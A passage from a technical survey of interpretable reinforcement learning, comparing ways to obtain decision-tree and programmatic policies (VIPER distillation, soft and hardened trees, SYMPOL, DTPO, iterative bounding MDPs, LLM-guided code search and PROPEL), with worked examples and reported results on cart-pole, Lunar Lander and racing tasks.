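VIPER scored 0.34 here and OMDT scored 1.00. The difference can't come from the teacher, which was exact, or from the restriction to a small tree, which lost no return. Whether greedy fitting is to blame in another task can be tested by fitting the same records, under the same size limit, with a solver that finds optimal trees for supervised learning. If the weighted error falls sharply and the return rises with it, CART's greedy fitting was the cause. A simpler test is to let CART grow two or three extra levels and then prune the tree, since a split that looks useless at first may turn out to be useful one level further down.

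Several of these causes may be present at once, and repairing one can hide or expose another. For instance, a more accurate tree-fitting method can lower the return if the labels reward agreement in the wrong states, because the tree will match those labels more closely. It is therefore best to change one thing at a time and recalculate the ledger after each change.

### What return leaves out

A student can match its teacher's return even though distillation copies none of the teacher's internal features, the intermediate quantities that a neural network computes between its inputs and its output. The teacher in Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment had learned to find the ball and the paddle on the screen, but the tree relies on a separate program to do this. An engineer adapting the controller to a game with different graphics might be able to reuse the network's early layers, but could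 reuse nothing from the tree for the visual part. We also cannot tell from the pendulum tree whether its teacher computes anything like pole urgency, because the researchers supplied that input themselves.

The teacher's uncertainty between actions disappears too. A policy-gradient teacher might push left with probability 0.51 in one state and 0.99 in another, but an ordinary tree outputs "left" in both. VIPER uses the probabilities only to weight the training records, so the finished tree doesn't contain them. An operator would therefore have no signal for making the controller request help in doubtful cases.

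Storing the teacher's average probabilities in each leaf restores only part of this. Suppose a leaf covers two states, visited equally often, and the average probability of pushing left is 0.5. The teacher may push left with probability near 0.5 in both states. Or it may push left with probability 0.99 in one and right with probability 0.99 in the other, in which case the teacher is confident and the leaf is too coarse. To tell these cases apart, the engineer also has to measure the teacher's uncertainty in each state and store the average for the leaf.

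Q-values also need to be interpreted with care. If two actions have almost the same Q-value, the teacher's estimated returns for them are almost equal, which suggests that the choice hardly matters. But those estimates may be badly wrong if few training episodes passed through that part of the task.

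## Training a decision tree policy directly from reward

If each leaf of a decision tree holds a probability for every action, a policy-gradient method can train the leaves much as it trains a network's outputs, because a small change in those probabilities makes a small change in the expected return. The tests have no such gradient, so they are harder to train. Vos and Verwer mention a method for autonomous driving in which experts write the tests and gradient descent adjusts only the leaves, but such a tree can be no better than the experts' tests allow. Other methods learn the tests as well, and they differ mainly in what they use instead of the missing gradient.

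### Soft trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each yes-or-no test with a smooth one. A state then goes partly down both branches. The share that goes down the "yes" branch is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of measurements, β holds a weight for each one, φ is the threshold and α is the steepness. As the weighted sum β·x rises past the threshold, μ increases smoothly from 0 to 1. The tree's output is an average of the leaves' action probabilities, weighted by the share of the state that reaches each leaf. The output now changes smoothly with every number in the tree, so PPO can adjust them all together.

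In a tree with one node, the effect of moving the threshold is proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of the state sent to one branch. The effect is largest when the state divides evenly between the branches and almost zero when nearly all of it goes to one branch, so a tree whose splits are already nearly hard is difficult to train further.

Silva and colleagues recommend policy gradients over Q-learning for these trees. They studied a row of four cells in which the two middle cells give a reward, so the agent should turn around between cells 2 and 3. A one-node tree needs a threshold of 2.5 to do this. Even with the correct values in the leaves, Q-learning's update to the threshold was zero at five positions. Only one of these was right, and training can stall at the others. The policy-gradient update was zero only at about 2.47. This is a tiny example, but Vos and Verwer give another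 reason to choose policy gradients, which is that they improve the policy only in the states it reaches. This suits a small tree, which has too few leaves to cover the others.

### What hardening changes

A soft tree is hard to read. Marton and colleagues print one for cart-pole whose root computes a weighted sum of all four measurements, and a reader would have to follow every branch at once and average the results. Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree after training:

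1. At each node, keep only the measurement with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight.
3. Send each state entirely down one branch.
4. Give each leaf its most probable action.

A one-node tree with made-up numbers shows how this can change the policy. Let the node put a weight of 1 on the pole's angle and 0.8 on its angular velocity, with a threshold of 0 and a steepness of 10. The "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "no" leaf with probability 0.1. Now suppose the pole leans 0.05 to the right and is turning left at 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.35, so μ is about 0.03, and the probability of pushing right is

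0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12

The soft tree pushes left 88% of the time, which slows the pole's leftward turn. Hardening keeps only the angle, because 1 is larger than 0.8, so the test becomes "is the angle above 0?" The angle is above 0, so the hardened tree pushes right every time, which speeds up the turn.

The weights are a poor guide here because they depend on the units. The angle in cart-pole never exceeds about 0.2 radians, so it adds at most 0.2 to the sum, while an angular velocity of 1 adds 0.8. If the angle were in degrees, its weight in the same soft policy would be about 0.017, and hardening would keep the angular velocity instead. Scaling the measurements to similar ranges before training should reduce this problem.

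Hardening can also remove an action. Suppose a lunar lander's tree has two leaves. One gives probabilities of 0.5 to firing the left engine, 0.45 to doing nothing and 0.05 to firing the right engine, and the other swaps the two engines' probabilities. For a state halfway between the leaves, the averages are 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so doing nothing is the most likely action. After hardening, each leaf takes only its own most likely action, which is firing an engine, so the lander can no longer choose to do nothing.

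Silva and colleagues measured the return before and after hardening, using the best tree for each task:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The cart-pole result is not dependable either. When Marton and colleagues repeated the procedure, hardening reduced the return there from 500 to 128.

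*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the term "information loss" for any gap between the trained policy and the applied one, whether the conversion is by distillation or by hardening. The soft tree is in effect a teacher, and hardening copies it more crudely than VIPER does, because none of the four steps checks the copy in the states it will visit. If the hardened tree fails, an engineer could still distil the soft tree with a method that makes this check, such as VIPER.

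When hardening works, the tree can be very easy to read. In the wildfire task, two drones have to stay above two fires that spread from the southeast of a map to the northwest. The hardened tree checks the distances to the north and west and never sends a drone south or east. That suits these fires, but a reader can see at once that the tree would be useless for a fire spreading the other way.

### Hardening the tree at every step

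In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) avoid the final conversion by hardening the tree each time it acts during training. Their trees are for continuous control, where the action is a quantity such as a steering angle. In their worked example, a node has weights of 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1, and the measurements are 2 and 3. The node keeps only the first measurement and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. A soft split on that value would send 95% of the state down the "yes" branch, but the hardened node sends all of it.

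To get a gradient from this hard choice, they use a device called the straight-through estimator. The longer account by Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, gives it as one line of code:

h = h_hard + h_soft − stop(h_soft)

The function "stop" leaves a number unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. In the forward pass, which computes the action, the two soft terms cancel and leave the hard choice (1 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 1). In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the first and last terms are constants, so the gradient is that of the soft choice.

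The rewards therefore come from the hard tree, while the direction of each update comes from a soft tree that never acts. An update that would improve the soft tree can fail to improve the hard one, or make it worse. But the next episodes use the hard tree, so their rewards reflect the update's effect on it.

The fairest test of this idea is on the four driving tasks, where Paleja and colleagues gave both kinds of tree 16 leaves with constant actions. The tree that stayed hard during training did better on all four than the soft tree hardened at the end. It scored 1,003.8 against 322.9 on a figure-eight track, and 374 against −43,526 in lane keeping.

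### Formulas in the leaves

A soft tree can blend two constant leaves into a whole range of forces, but a hard tree cannot. Paleja and colleagues make up for this by putting a linear formula in each leaf, and the designer chooses how many measurements each formula may use. Their results on a pole-balancing task with continuous force, where the maximum is 1,000, show the exchange:

| Tree | Leaves | Return |
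|---|---|---|
| Soft | 2 | 1,000 |
| Soft, hardened after training | 2 | 5 |
| Hard throughout, constant leaves | 32 | 984 |
| Hard throughout, one measurement per leaf | 8 | 1,000 |
| Hard throughout, two measurements per leaf | 4 | 1,000 |
| Hard throughout, three measurements per leaf | 2 | 1,000 |

The second row overstates the harm from hardening, since no tree with two constant leaves could push smoothly. The lower rows show that richer leaves can replace tests. An engineer used to linear controllers may find two formulas easier to read than 32 constants, but someone who wants to know when the controller pushes left can read that directly from the constants.

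On harder tasks the formulas get longer. An eight-leaf tree controlling a lander scored 190 when each formula used one measurement. It scored 300 when each used all eight measurements, about the same as a network with 68,610 parameters. The second tree has a formula for each of two engine controls in every leaf, or 16 formulas with eight weights each. A person could calculate any single action by hand, but would struggle to say in general what the lander does. Vos and Verwer also criticize linear leaves for making these trees harder to interpret.

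### SYMPOL

SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, also combines a hard tree with the straight-through estimator, but its leaves hold plain actions. It trains the tree with PPO. Each node computes

S(s) = round( σ( ι·s − ι·τ ) )

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in a soft node, s is the list of measurements and τ a list of thresholds. The vector ι contains a single 1, which selects the measurement to test, and zeros elsewhere. The output is 1 if the selected measurement is above its threshold and 0 if it is below.

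Every node stores a selection weight and a threshold for each measurement, and it tests the measurement with the largest weight. In cart-pole, a node that tests the angle also stores a threshold for the angular velocity. If training raises the velocity's weight above the angle's, the node switches to testing the velocity against that threshold.

If a node tests the angle against 0.04 and the current angle is 0.02, the curve gives σ(−0.02) = 0.495, which rounds to 0. The true gradient with respect to the threshold is zero, but in the backward pass SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, about 0.25 here. The advantage of the action then determines which way the threshold moves.

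This slope is only a rough guide. In unscaled units, a cart-pole angle and its threshold can differ by at most about 0.4, and over that range the slope stays between 0.24 and 0.25. A state far from the threshold therefore affects it almost as strongly as a state that would switch branches if the threshold moved slightly.

Training is also unstable, because after a change near the root the next batch of experience may look quite unlike the last. Marton and colleagues made three changes to deal with this:

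- **Growing rollouts.** A rollout is the experience collected between two rounds of training. SYMPOL starts with short rollouts and doubles their length in stages, up to 128 times the original. An early pendulum policy just keeps toppling over, and a few steps are enough to show that. A better policy produces longer and more varied episodes, and judging a change to it takes more of them.
- **Growing batches.** The number of records behind each update grows at the same rate. Small batches give noisy gradients, which help the tree try different splits early on. Large batches later make it less likely that noise will overturn a good split near the root.
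- **Weight decay.** The optimiser keeps shrinking the selection weights and the leaf values towards zero, so that no measurement gets so far ahead that another cannot overtake it. It leaves the thresholds alone, because shrinking a threshold would simply put the split in the wrong place.

When they removed these changes one at a time, the average score on their control tasks fell each time.

SYMPOL always trains a complete tree, usually seven levels deep with 255 nodes, and then deletes the nodes that have no effect. For example, if a state has already passed the test "x ≤ 0.5", a later test "x ≤ 0.6" on the same path is always true. The cart-pole trees still averaged 39 nodes after this pruning, although seven are enough for the task, so an engineer who wants the smallest readable tree should also try a lower depth. One SYMPOL tree for MountainCar accelerates the car in the direction it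 is already moving and uses its position mainly to decide how hard.

### DTPO

DTPO, by Vos and Verwer, needs no gradient through the tree at all. It computes how the tree's outputs ought to change, then fits a new tree to the changed outputs:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action.
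4. Shift the action probabilities in each recorded state towards the actions that did better than expected.
5. Fit a new regression tree, one that predicts numbers, to the shifted probabilities.
6. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective. Otherwise keep the old one.
7. Repeat from step 2, for 1,500 rounds in the main experiments.

The objective in step 6 is the average, over the recorded steps, of

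(new probability of the action taken / old probability) × advantage

It rises when the new tree makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. For the shift in step 4, let l be the list of logarithms of the old tree's action probabilities in a state. The target for the new tree is

Y = softmax( l + η ∇L(l) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the objective with respect to those logarithms, η is the learning rate, and softmax turns the result back into probabilities that sum to 1. The gradient applies only to the tree's outputs, which can vary smoothly, not to its tests.

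Suppose the first tree, a single leaf, pushes left or right with equal probability. In one recorded state, the pole leans right, and pushing right has an advantage of +1. In another, it leans left, and pushing right has an advantage of −1. With η = 1, and counting only each step's own term in the objective, the target probability for pushing right becomes 0.73 in the first state and 0.27 in the second. A single leaf can't match both targets, but a split on the pole's angle can, so the regression algorithm adds that split. If the next round gave the same advantages, the first target would rise from 0.73 to 0.82.

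DTPO rebuilds the whole tree every round, so it can replace a bad split at the root, which methods that only add splits cannot do. Rebuilding is also why it needs so much data. A neural network's weights retain what it learned from earlier batches, and each update changes them only slightly. DTPO fits each new tree to the current batch alone, so the old tree's behaviour carries over only through the states recorded in that batch. With 16 leaves, 10,000 records average 625 per leaf. A leaf that handles near-falls may get only a few, especially once the policy balances well, and the next tree may then leave it out. Vos and Verwer suggest batches of 50,000 for more complex tasks.

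The check in step 6 is necessary because the regression algorithm minimises squared error, and a tree that fits the targets fairly closely can still have a worse objective value. Even with the check, DTPO can converge to a mediocre policy that no single refit improves. Vos and Verwer acknowledge this problem, which most policy-gradient methods share.

The finished tree has to choose one action per leaf, so every ten rounds DTPO copies the tree, makes each leaf in the copy always take its most probable action, and tests the copy on fresh episodes. At the end, it returns the copy that scored best. DTPO is therefore unlikely to select a tree that performs well only when its actions are partly random.

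### The neural network that stays behind

Both SYMPOL and DTPO train a neural network alongside the tree. It estimates the value of each state, V(s), and the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate the advantages. The basic quantity is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. If the network expects 60 more steps before a push and 20 after it, then with γ = 1 the push has a δ of 1 + 20 − 60 = −39. The algorithm can blame that push straight away, without waiting for the pole to fall and then working out which of the last 20 pushes was at fault. In practice both methods add up the δ values of the following steps as well, with weights that shrink over time, so that one bad estimate matters less.

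When training ends, the engineer discards the network. It influenced which tree the algorithm found, but the tree chooses actions without it, so nobody has to read it. If the network's estimates are poor, the tree will probably be poor too, but that is a search shortfall rather than a conversion loss, because the tree never copied the network's decisions. Using a network also seems to help, since performance fell when Marton and colleagues gave the value estimator the same tree architecture as the policy.

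### Evolutionary and formula search

An algorithm can also work without gradients and judge whole policies by their return. Evolutionary search starts with a population of random trees and runs each one in the task. It keeps the best, makes altered copies by changing a threshold, replacing a test or swapping branches between two trees, and repeats. Formula search can work the same way on algebraic expressions, where a change might replace a plus sign with a minus or insert a new term. Such a search produced the cart-pole formulas with a complexity score of 13. The search can mix tests, formulas and whole-number settings freely, and it can subtract a penalty for size from each score to favor readable policies from the start. However, it needs many episodes, because a return of 180 doesn't identify which of a tree's tests was at fault, and the search has to try many changes that turn out to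 be useless. Marton and colleagues consider these methods slower and harder to fit into standard reinforcement learning software.

### Controllers written by a language model

A large language model can make the changes less random, because it can read a program and suggest a sensible revision. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* tests this with a system called MLES. It keeps a pool of 16 Python controllers, each with a short explanation of its strategy, its score, and images of how it behaved. In each step, the language model receives one or more controllers and one of four instructions: devise a different strategy, combine what several controllers have in common, correct a fault visible in the images, or adjust the important numbers. MLES then runs the new controller and keeps the 16 best.

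The researchers ran MLES five times each on Lunar Lander and Car Racing, with 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini per run. They also ran the same kind of search without images and trained PPO with the same number of episodes. A Lunar Lander score above 1 means a safe landing in every episode, and a perfect Car Racing score is 100.

| Controller | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
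|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Code search without images | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO network | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

MLES and PPO performed about equally well on the test episodes. The drop from 1.09 to 0.82 on Lunar Lander suggests that the programs were overfitted to the five training landings, and an obvious remedy would be to train on more. The starting program also mattered. Without one, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.67 in training on Lunar Lander, although the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01. Both tasks are popular benchmarks, so the language models' training data may have included solutions to them. Controlling an unfamiliar machine would be a harder test.

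Language models are less good at choosing exact numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model write only the program's structure. Their system replaces every number in the code with an adjustable parameter, changes the parameters at random, and keeps changes that improve the return. With 100 such trials per program and the same total running time, the return rose from 575 to 755 on a task of catching a ball in a cup, and from 62 to 181 for a four-legged robot.

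All their best programs are under 35 lines, but short code can still be unclear. The ball-in-cup controller tests whether the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test always passes and has no effect on what the controller does. In the comment above it, the language model describes it as a refinement of the horizontal movement. SYMPOL's pruning removes such tests from trees automatically, and an engineer should remove them from generated code before asking anyone to review it.

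Scores for generated controllers need the same care. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolved a 59-line lander controller that follows different rules at three heights. For example, near the ground it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than 0.2. The controller landed successfully in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for a PPO network, but its average reward was 144, compared with the network's 214. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes. If the success rates also come from ten episodes, the controller made only one more successful landing than the network.

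## Why direct training can fail and how a neural network can help

SYMPOL and DTPO search for a good tree by modifying a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the task so that an ordinary reinforcement learner can solve it with a neural network that converts exactly into a decision tree. Nothing is lost in the conversion, but in later experiments this kind of training often failed, even on a grid of four cells.

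### Asking questions before acting

In the changed task, the agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each measurement, not the measurement itself. At the start of every decision, these bounds are as wide as possible. The agent can take one of the task's normal actions, or it can ask a question such as "is the pole's angle ≤ 0?" A question leaves the cart and pole where they are, and the answer narrows the bounds. A normal action moves the cart and resets the bounds, so the agent has to start asking again. Each question earns a fixed reward ζ (zeta). Topin and colleagues make it a small penalty, which discourages needless questions.

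A policy for this task is a decision tree if it meets three conditions. It must use only the bounds, because an agent that saw the measurements would have no reason to ask about them. It can't remember earlier decisions, because a tree starts again at its root every time. It must always make the same choice for the same bounds. To write out the tree, a short program starts by giving the policy the widest bounds. If the policy asks a question, the program creates a test and gives the policy the bounds for each of the two answers. It repeats this until every path ends in a normal action. A policy that asks questions forever has no finite tree, so a depth limit is useful.

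The agent chooses its thresholds from a fixed set of options, which adds a small restriction on the tree. For cart-pole, Topin and colleagues let it split the current range of a measurement at a quarter, a half or three quarters. They treat the pole's angle as lying between −0.14 and 0.14, so the first question about the angle can use −0.07, 0 or 0.07. A depth-2 tree can't use the threshold of 0.04 from the cart tree at the start of the report, and the closest it can get is 0.035.

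Ordinary Q-learning has trouble with this task because every normal action leads to the same observation, "nothing known", so a push that saves the pole appears to have the same result as one that will make it fall. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second, "omniscient" Q-function that takes the real measurements as input and supplies the targets for the first. Only the first chooses actions, so the engineer can discard the second after training, as with the value network in SYMPOL and DTPO.

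### One pass through the grid

Kohler and colleagues tested the idea on their four-cell grid, where the best one-test tree goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Any action taken in the goal cell, at the lower right, earns 1, and other moves earn nothing. An agent that follows this tree from the upper left cell does the following:

| Step | Cell | What the agent knows | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
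| 1 | Upper left | Nothing | Ask "x ≤ 1?" | ζ |
| 2 | Upper left | x ≤ 1 | Go right | 0 |
| 3 | Upper right | Nothing | Ask "x ≤ 1?" | ζ |
| 4 | Upper right | x > 1 | Go down | 0 |
| 5 | Goal | Nothing | Ask "x ≤ 1?" | ζ |
| 6 | Goal | x > 1 | Go down | 1 |

Steps 5 and 6 then repeat forever. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.5, the discounted return from the goal cell is

(ζ + γ) / (1 − γ²) ≈ 74.9

and the average over the four possible starting cells is about 73.9. A policy that always goes right gets 100 from the goal cell, 99 from the lower left and nothing from the two upper cells, for an average of 49.75.

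The grid experiment rewards questions because each one takes up a whole time step, so an agent at the goal spends half its time asking instead of collecting rewards of 1. If questions earned nothing, the tree would be worth only 48.8, slightly less than the single fixed action. Topin and colleagues avoid most of this loss by giving questions their own discount factor, close to 1. If questions carried no reward or penalty and were not discounted, the tree would be worth about 99. The grid experiment therefore gives the learner less incentive to find the tree than the original design would.

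### What goes wrong when the measurements are hidden

A task whose state the agent can't fully observe is a partially observable Markov decision process. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. If it remembers moving right from the left-hand column, it can infer that it is now in the right-hand one. But a tree has no memory. Kohler and colleagues show that growing a tree by asking questions amounts to finding the best deterministic policy without memory for a partially observable task. This problem is NP-hard in general, even when every probability and reward is known, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

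The grid has nine possible sets of bounds and six choices for each (four moves and two questions), which makes 6⁹, or about ten million, policies. Trying every policy quickly becomes impractical as problems grow, but a computer could check all of these, so NP-hardness doesn't explain why learning fails on a problem this small. The way Q-learning updates its estimates is a better explanation.

Suppose Q-learning has already found the right tree and now compares asking with going down before the agent knows anything. Going down is slightly better in the goal cell, at 75.1 against 74.9, because the agent collects its reward one step sooner. It is also slightly better in both upper cells. It is worse only in the lower left cell, by about 0.7, because the agent hits the wall and stays where it is. The learner can't tell the four cells apart, so it averages over its visits, and in a long episode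 an agent following a good tree spends nearly all its time in the goal cell. Going down without asking therefore has the higher average value.

Switching to the action with the higher Q-value can't make the policy worse in a fully visible task, but it can here. The value of 75.1 was calculated for an agent that skips the question once and then goes back to using the tree, but the new policy always skips it, in every cell. The agent therefore always goes down and never reaches the goal if it starts on the left, so the average return falls to 49.75. More generally, Kohler and colleagues state that updating the value of one observation can change the values of all the others, because it changes how often the agent is in each hidden state.

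Policy-gradient methods can fail in a different way, by learning a policy that goes right or down at random. This policy needs no questions, soon reaches the goal from anywhere, and is worth about 98.5, compared with 73.9 for the tree. But it isn't a deterministic tree, and replacing its random choice with the more likely action again gives a policy that always takes the same action.

### How often training found the tree

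Kohler and colleagues first tried 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 training runs for each. Over almost all of this range, the one-test tree is the best deterministic policy. They used Q-learning, its close relative Sarsa, and a policy-gradient method. They also tested an "asymmetric" version of each, which uses the hidden state during training, much as Topin and colleagues do. None of the six algorithms reliably found the one-test tree. In nearly every run at ζ = 0.5, Q-learning ended with a policy that always takes the same action.

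Q-learning might have failed because of poor settings, so a further experiment fixed ζ at 0.5 and tested 192 combinations of settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Q-learning found the one-test tree in about 3% of runs. When given the current cell, it found the best policy in 50% of runs, even when the task still offered questions and rewarded asking them. The extra actions for asking questions therefore don't explain the difficulty.

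The 3% and the 50% are both averages over many settings, some of them bad. The asymmetric methods did better, and asymmetric Q-learning succeeded in all ten runs with the best of 768 combinations of settings. This kind of training can therefore work, but finding those settings took thousands of runs of a million steps each, for a tree with only one test. An engineer with a slow simulator could not do that many.

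### When nothing important is hidden

To check that the hidden state was responsible, Kohler and colleagues repeated the experiment on a classification task with four data points. The agent again asks questions, but its normal actions are now guesses at a label. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. After each guess, the next data point comes up at random, whatever the agent guessed.

The agent still can't see the data point, but it no longer needs to. If three of the four points with x ≤ 1 were red, guessing red after that answer would be right 75% of the time, whatever the policy did elsewhere. Such proportions are fixed here, whereas in a control task they depend on where the policy's earlier actions have taken the agent. The bounds therefore contain everything needed to predict the next reward and the next bounds, so the task is an ordinary Markov decision process. All three standard methods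 consistently found the best tree.

These learners stored their estimates in tables. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) had already found, in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, that training with neural networks can fail even on classification. Their seven tasks had 16 data points each, and a tree of depth 2 could solve all of them. PPO and a similar method did not consistently find the best tree, even though both had access to the hidden data during training. A version of the algorithm with tables and exact gradients always did. When they replaced the policy's table with a network, training soon settled on worse policies. When they replaced the table of Q-values with a network, some runs succeeded but many did not.

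Agents trained with PPO often ended up asking no questions. A question helps only if the agent knows how to use the answer, which it doesn't at the start of training. So early in training the agent becomes less likely to ask questions, and it gets fewer chances to learn how to use the answers. A change to the update rule made the exact method much less sensitive to errors in the Q-values, and for classification there is a proof that the modified method approaches the best tree. It was still an open question whether any method has such a guarantee for control tasks.

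### Two sets of cart-pole results

Topin and colleagues had reported much better results. They tested trees of depth 2 on cart-pole, where the maximum score was 200. Over 50 trials, their DQN version averaged 198.7 and their PPO version 199.3. A third version, which looks up similar past experiences instead of using a neural network, scored 200, as did VIPER.

Topin and colleagues also designed a task to show why someone might train a tree directly. A car drives along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit of distance, and the other two have potholes that each reduce the reward by 5. A large tree can switch lanes to avoid every pothole. When the trees' depth was limited, VIPER still trained them to copy a teacher that dodges potholes, and they scored badly because they had too few tests to dodge them all. The directly trained trees stayed in the first lane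 when they couldn't dodge reliably. This is a real advantage of optimising the return, although the task was designed to show it.

Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce the cart-pole results in 2026 and got much lower scores. They tested several ways of limiting the depth, each with ζ set to −0.01 and to 0.01, and ran each combination 20 times. The best average score was 139 for PPO and 53 for DQN. With ζ at its original value of −0.01, the best averages were 119 for PPO and 24 for DQN.

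| Method | Best average | Best tree | Most common tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with questions | 139 | 175 | 12 |
| DQN with questions | 53 | 160 | 9.5 |

Direct training most often produced trees that either pushed the same way every time or repeated the same test forever. It also produced some good trees, but an engineer would have to run it many times and keep the best. Distilling ordinary networks with DAgger and VIPER typically produced a tree that scored 185, and the best scored 200. Most of the distilled trees had the same structure, testing the pole's angular velocity with slightly different thresholds.

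It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ so much. The original paper did not explain how it limited the depth, so Kohler and colleagues had to guess. They also used a plain DQN, while the original used a variant with a different network design. Topin and colleagues' appendix lists a million training episodes for the DQN version, while the reproduction ran for a million steps. If "episodes" is not a mistake, the original learner had far more experience. The reproduction is therefore stronger evidence that the method is fragile than that the original results were wrong.

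Some direct training methods also avoid this failure. SYMPOL and DTPO receive every measurement at each step and don't spend time on questions. They have a milder form of the problem, since all the states that reach one leaf must share an action. Kohler and colleagues consider trying to overcome the partial observability a poor research direction. They recommend imitation or trees whose structure is fixed in advance, and put SYMPOL and DTPO in the fixed-structure group.

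### PROPEL: improving a program through a network

A neural network can also help by showing how to improve a transparent policy that already exists. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PROPEL, which alternates between training on the reward and distillation:

1. Start with a program π, such as a simple hand-written controller.
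2. Add a neural network f that corrects the program's action, so that the combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number.
3. Keep the program fixed and train the network on the reward.
4. Fit a new program to the actions of h, collecting states in repeated rounds as DAgger does.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new program and a fresh network.

Suppose a program steers a car by 0.30 in some bend, the network outputs 0.5, and λ is 0.1. The combined policy steers by 0.35. If the best-fitting new program steers by 0.34 there, it reproduces most of the network's correction, and the next network's correction is added to 0.34.

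Step 4 is an ordinary distillation, but its teacher is easier to copy than usual. A network trained on its own may behave in ways that no short program can reproduce, a mismatch that *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) calls the representation gap. PROPEL's teacher stays close to the last program, which limits how much performance each copy can lose. Training the next network may recover what a copy loses, whereas VIPER never retrains its teacher.

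Verma and colleagues prove a bound on the result. Rewritten in terms of return, and up to a constant factor, it is

J(best program) − average J over T rounds ≤ σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their systematic error, and ε is the error in fitting each program. The bound is relative to the best program in the chosen language, not the best network. Errors from separate rounds don't accumulate, but more rounds can't remove ε or β, so the bound stays loose if the programs fit badly.

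The proof also assumes that a policy that averages the actions of two others never earns less than the average of their returns. This is false in many control tasks. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average drives straight into it. The bound therefore explains why the method is sensible but doesn't guarantee its performance on a real track.

The choice of programming language also restricts which policies a program can express. *DiPRL* acknowledges this limit in its own language, which lacks the loops and operators for time that the best strategy for a long task may need.

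### What PROPEL's experiments support

The main tests used TORCS, a racing simulator in which the controller reads 29 sensors and sets the steering, accelerator and brake. Verma and colleagues trained programs and trees with PROPEL. For comparison, they trained a network with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. They then distilled the network into a program with NDPS, an earlier method, and into a tree with VIPER. The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 runs and the share of runs that crashed. "None" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

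| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written start | 313 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 79 (24%) | 101 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 163 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 111 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
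| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL looks far better on the two hardest tracks, but the comparison isn't fair because PROPEL began with a slow hand-written controller that never crashed, while NDPS and VIPER had to copy networks that mostly crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from the DDPG networks instead, it crashed on those two tracks exactly as often as the networks did. Much of its advantage there evidently came from the starting controller.

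The easier tracks, with the same DDPG start, are a better test of the alternation itself. On G-Track and a fifth track, E-Road, PROPEL's programs were 10% and 15% faster than those from NDPS, and its trees were 6% and 2% faster than VIPER's. Both also crashed less often. On Aalborg, the programs were faster but crashed slightly more often, and more than half of the trees crashed. Repeated projection seems to help when the network is reasonably good, but it doesn't make up for a bad one.

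Two smaller tasks give stronger support, because the starting controllers were poor and the DDPG networks were good:

| Controller | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written start | 0.6 | −876 |
| DDPG network | 97.2 | −133 |
| NDPS program | 67.0 | −436 |
| VIPER tree | 64.9 | −394 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −188 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139 |

A single round of copying lost about a third of the return on MountainCar, while PROPEL lost almost none. But Deproost and colleagues later distilled a MountainCar network into linear formulas with no loss, so the poor results from NDPS and VIPER may be due more to their student models than to distillation.

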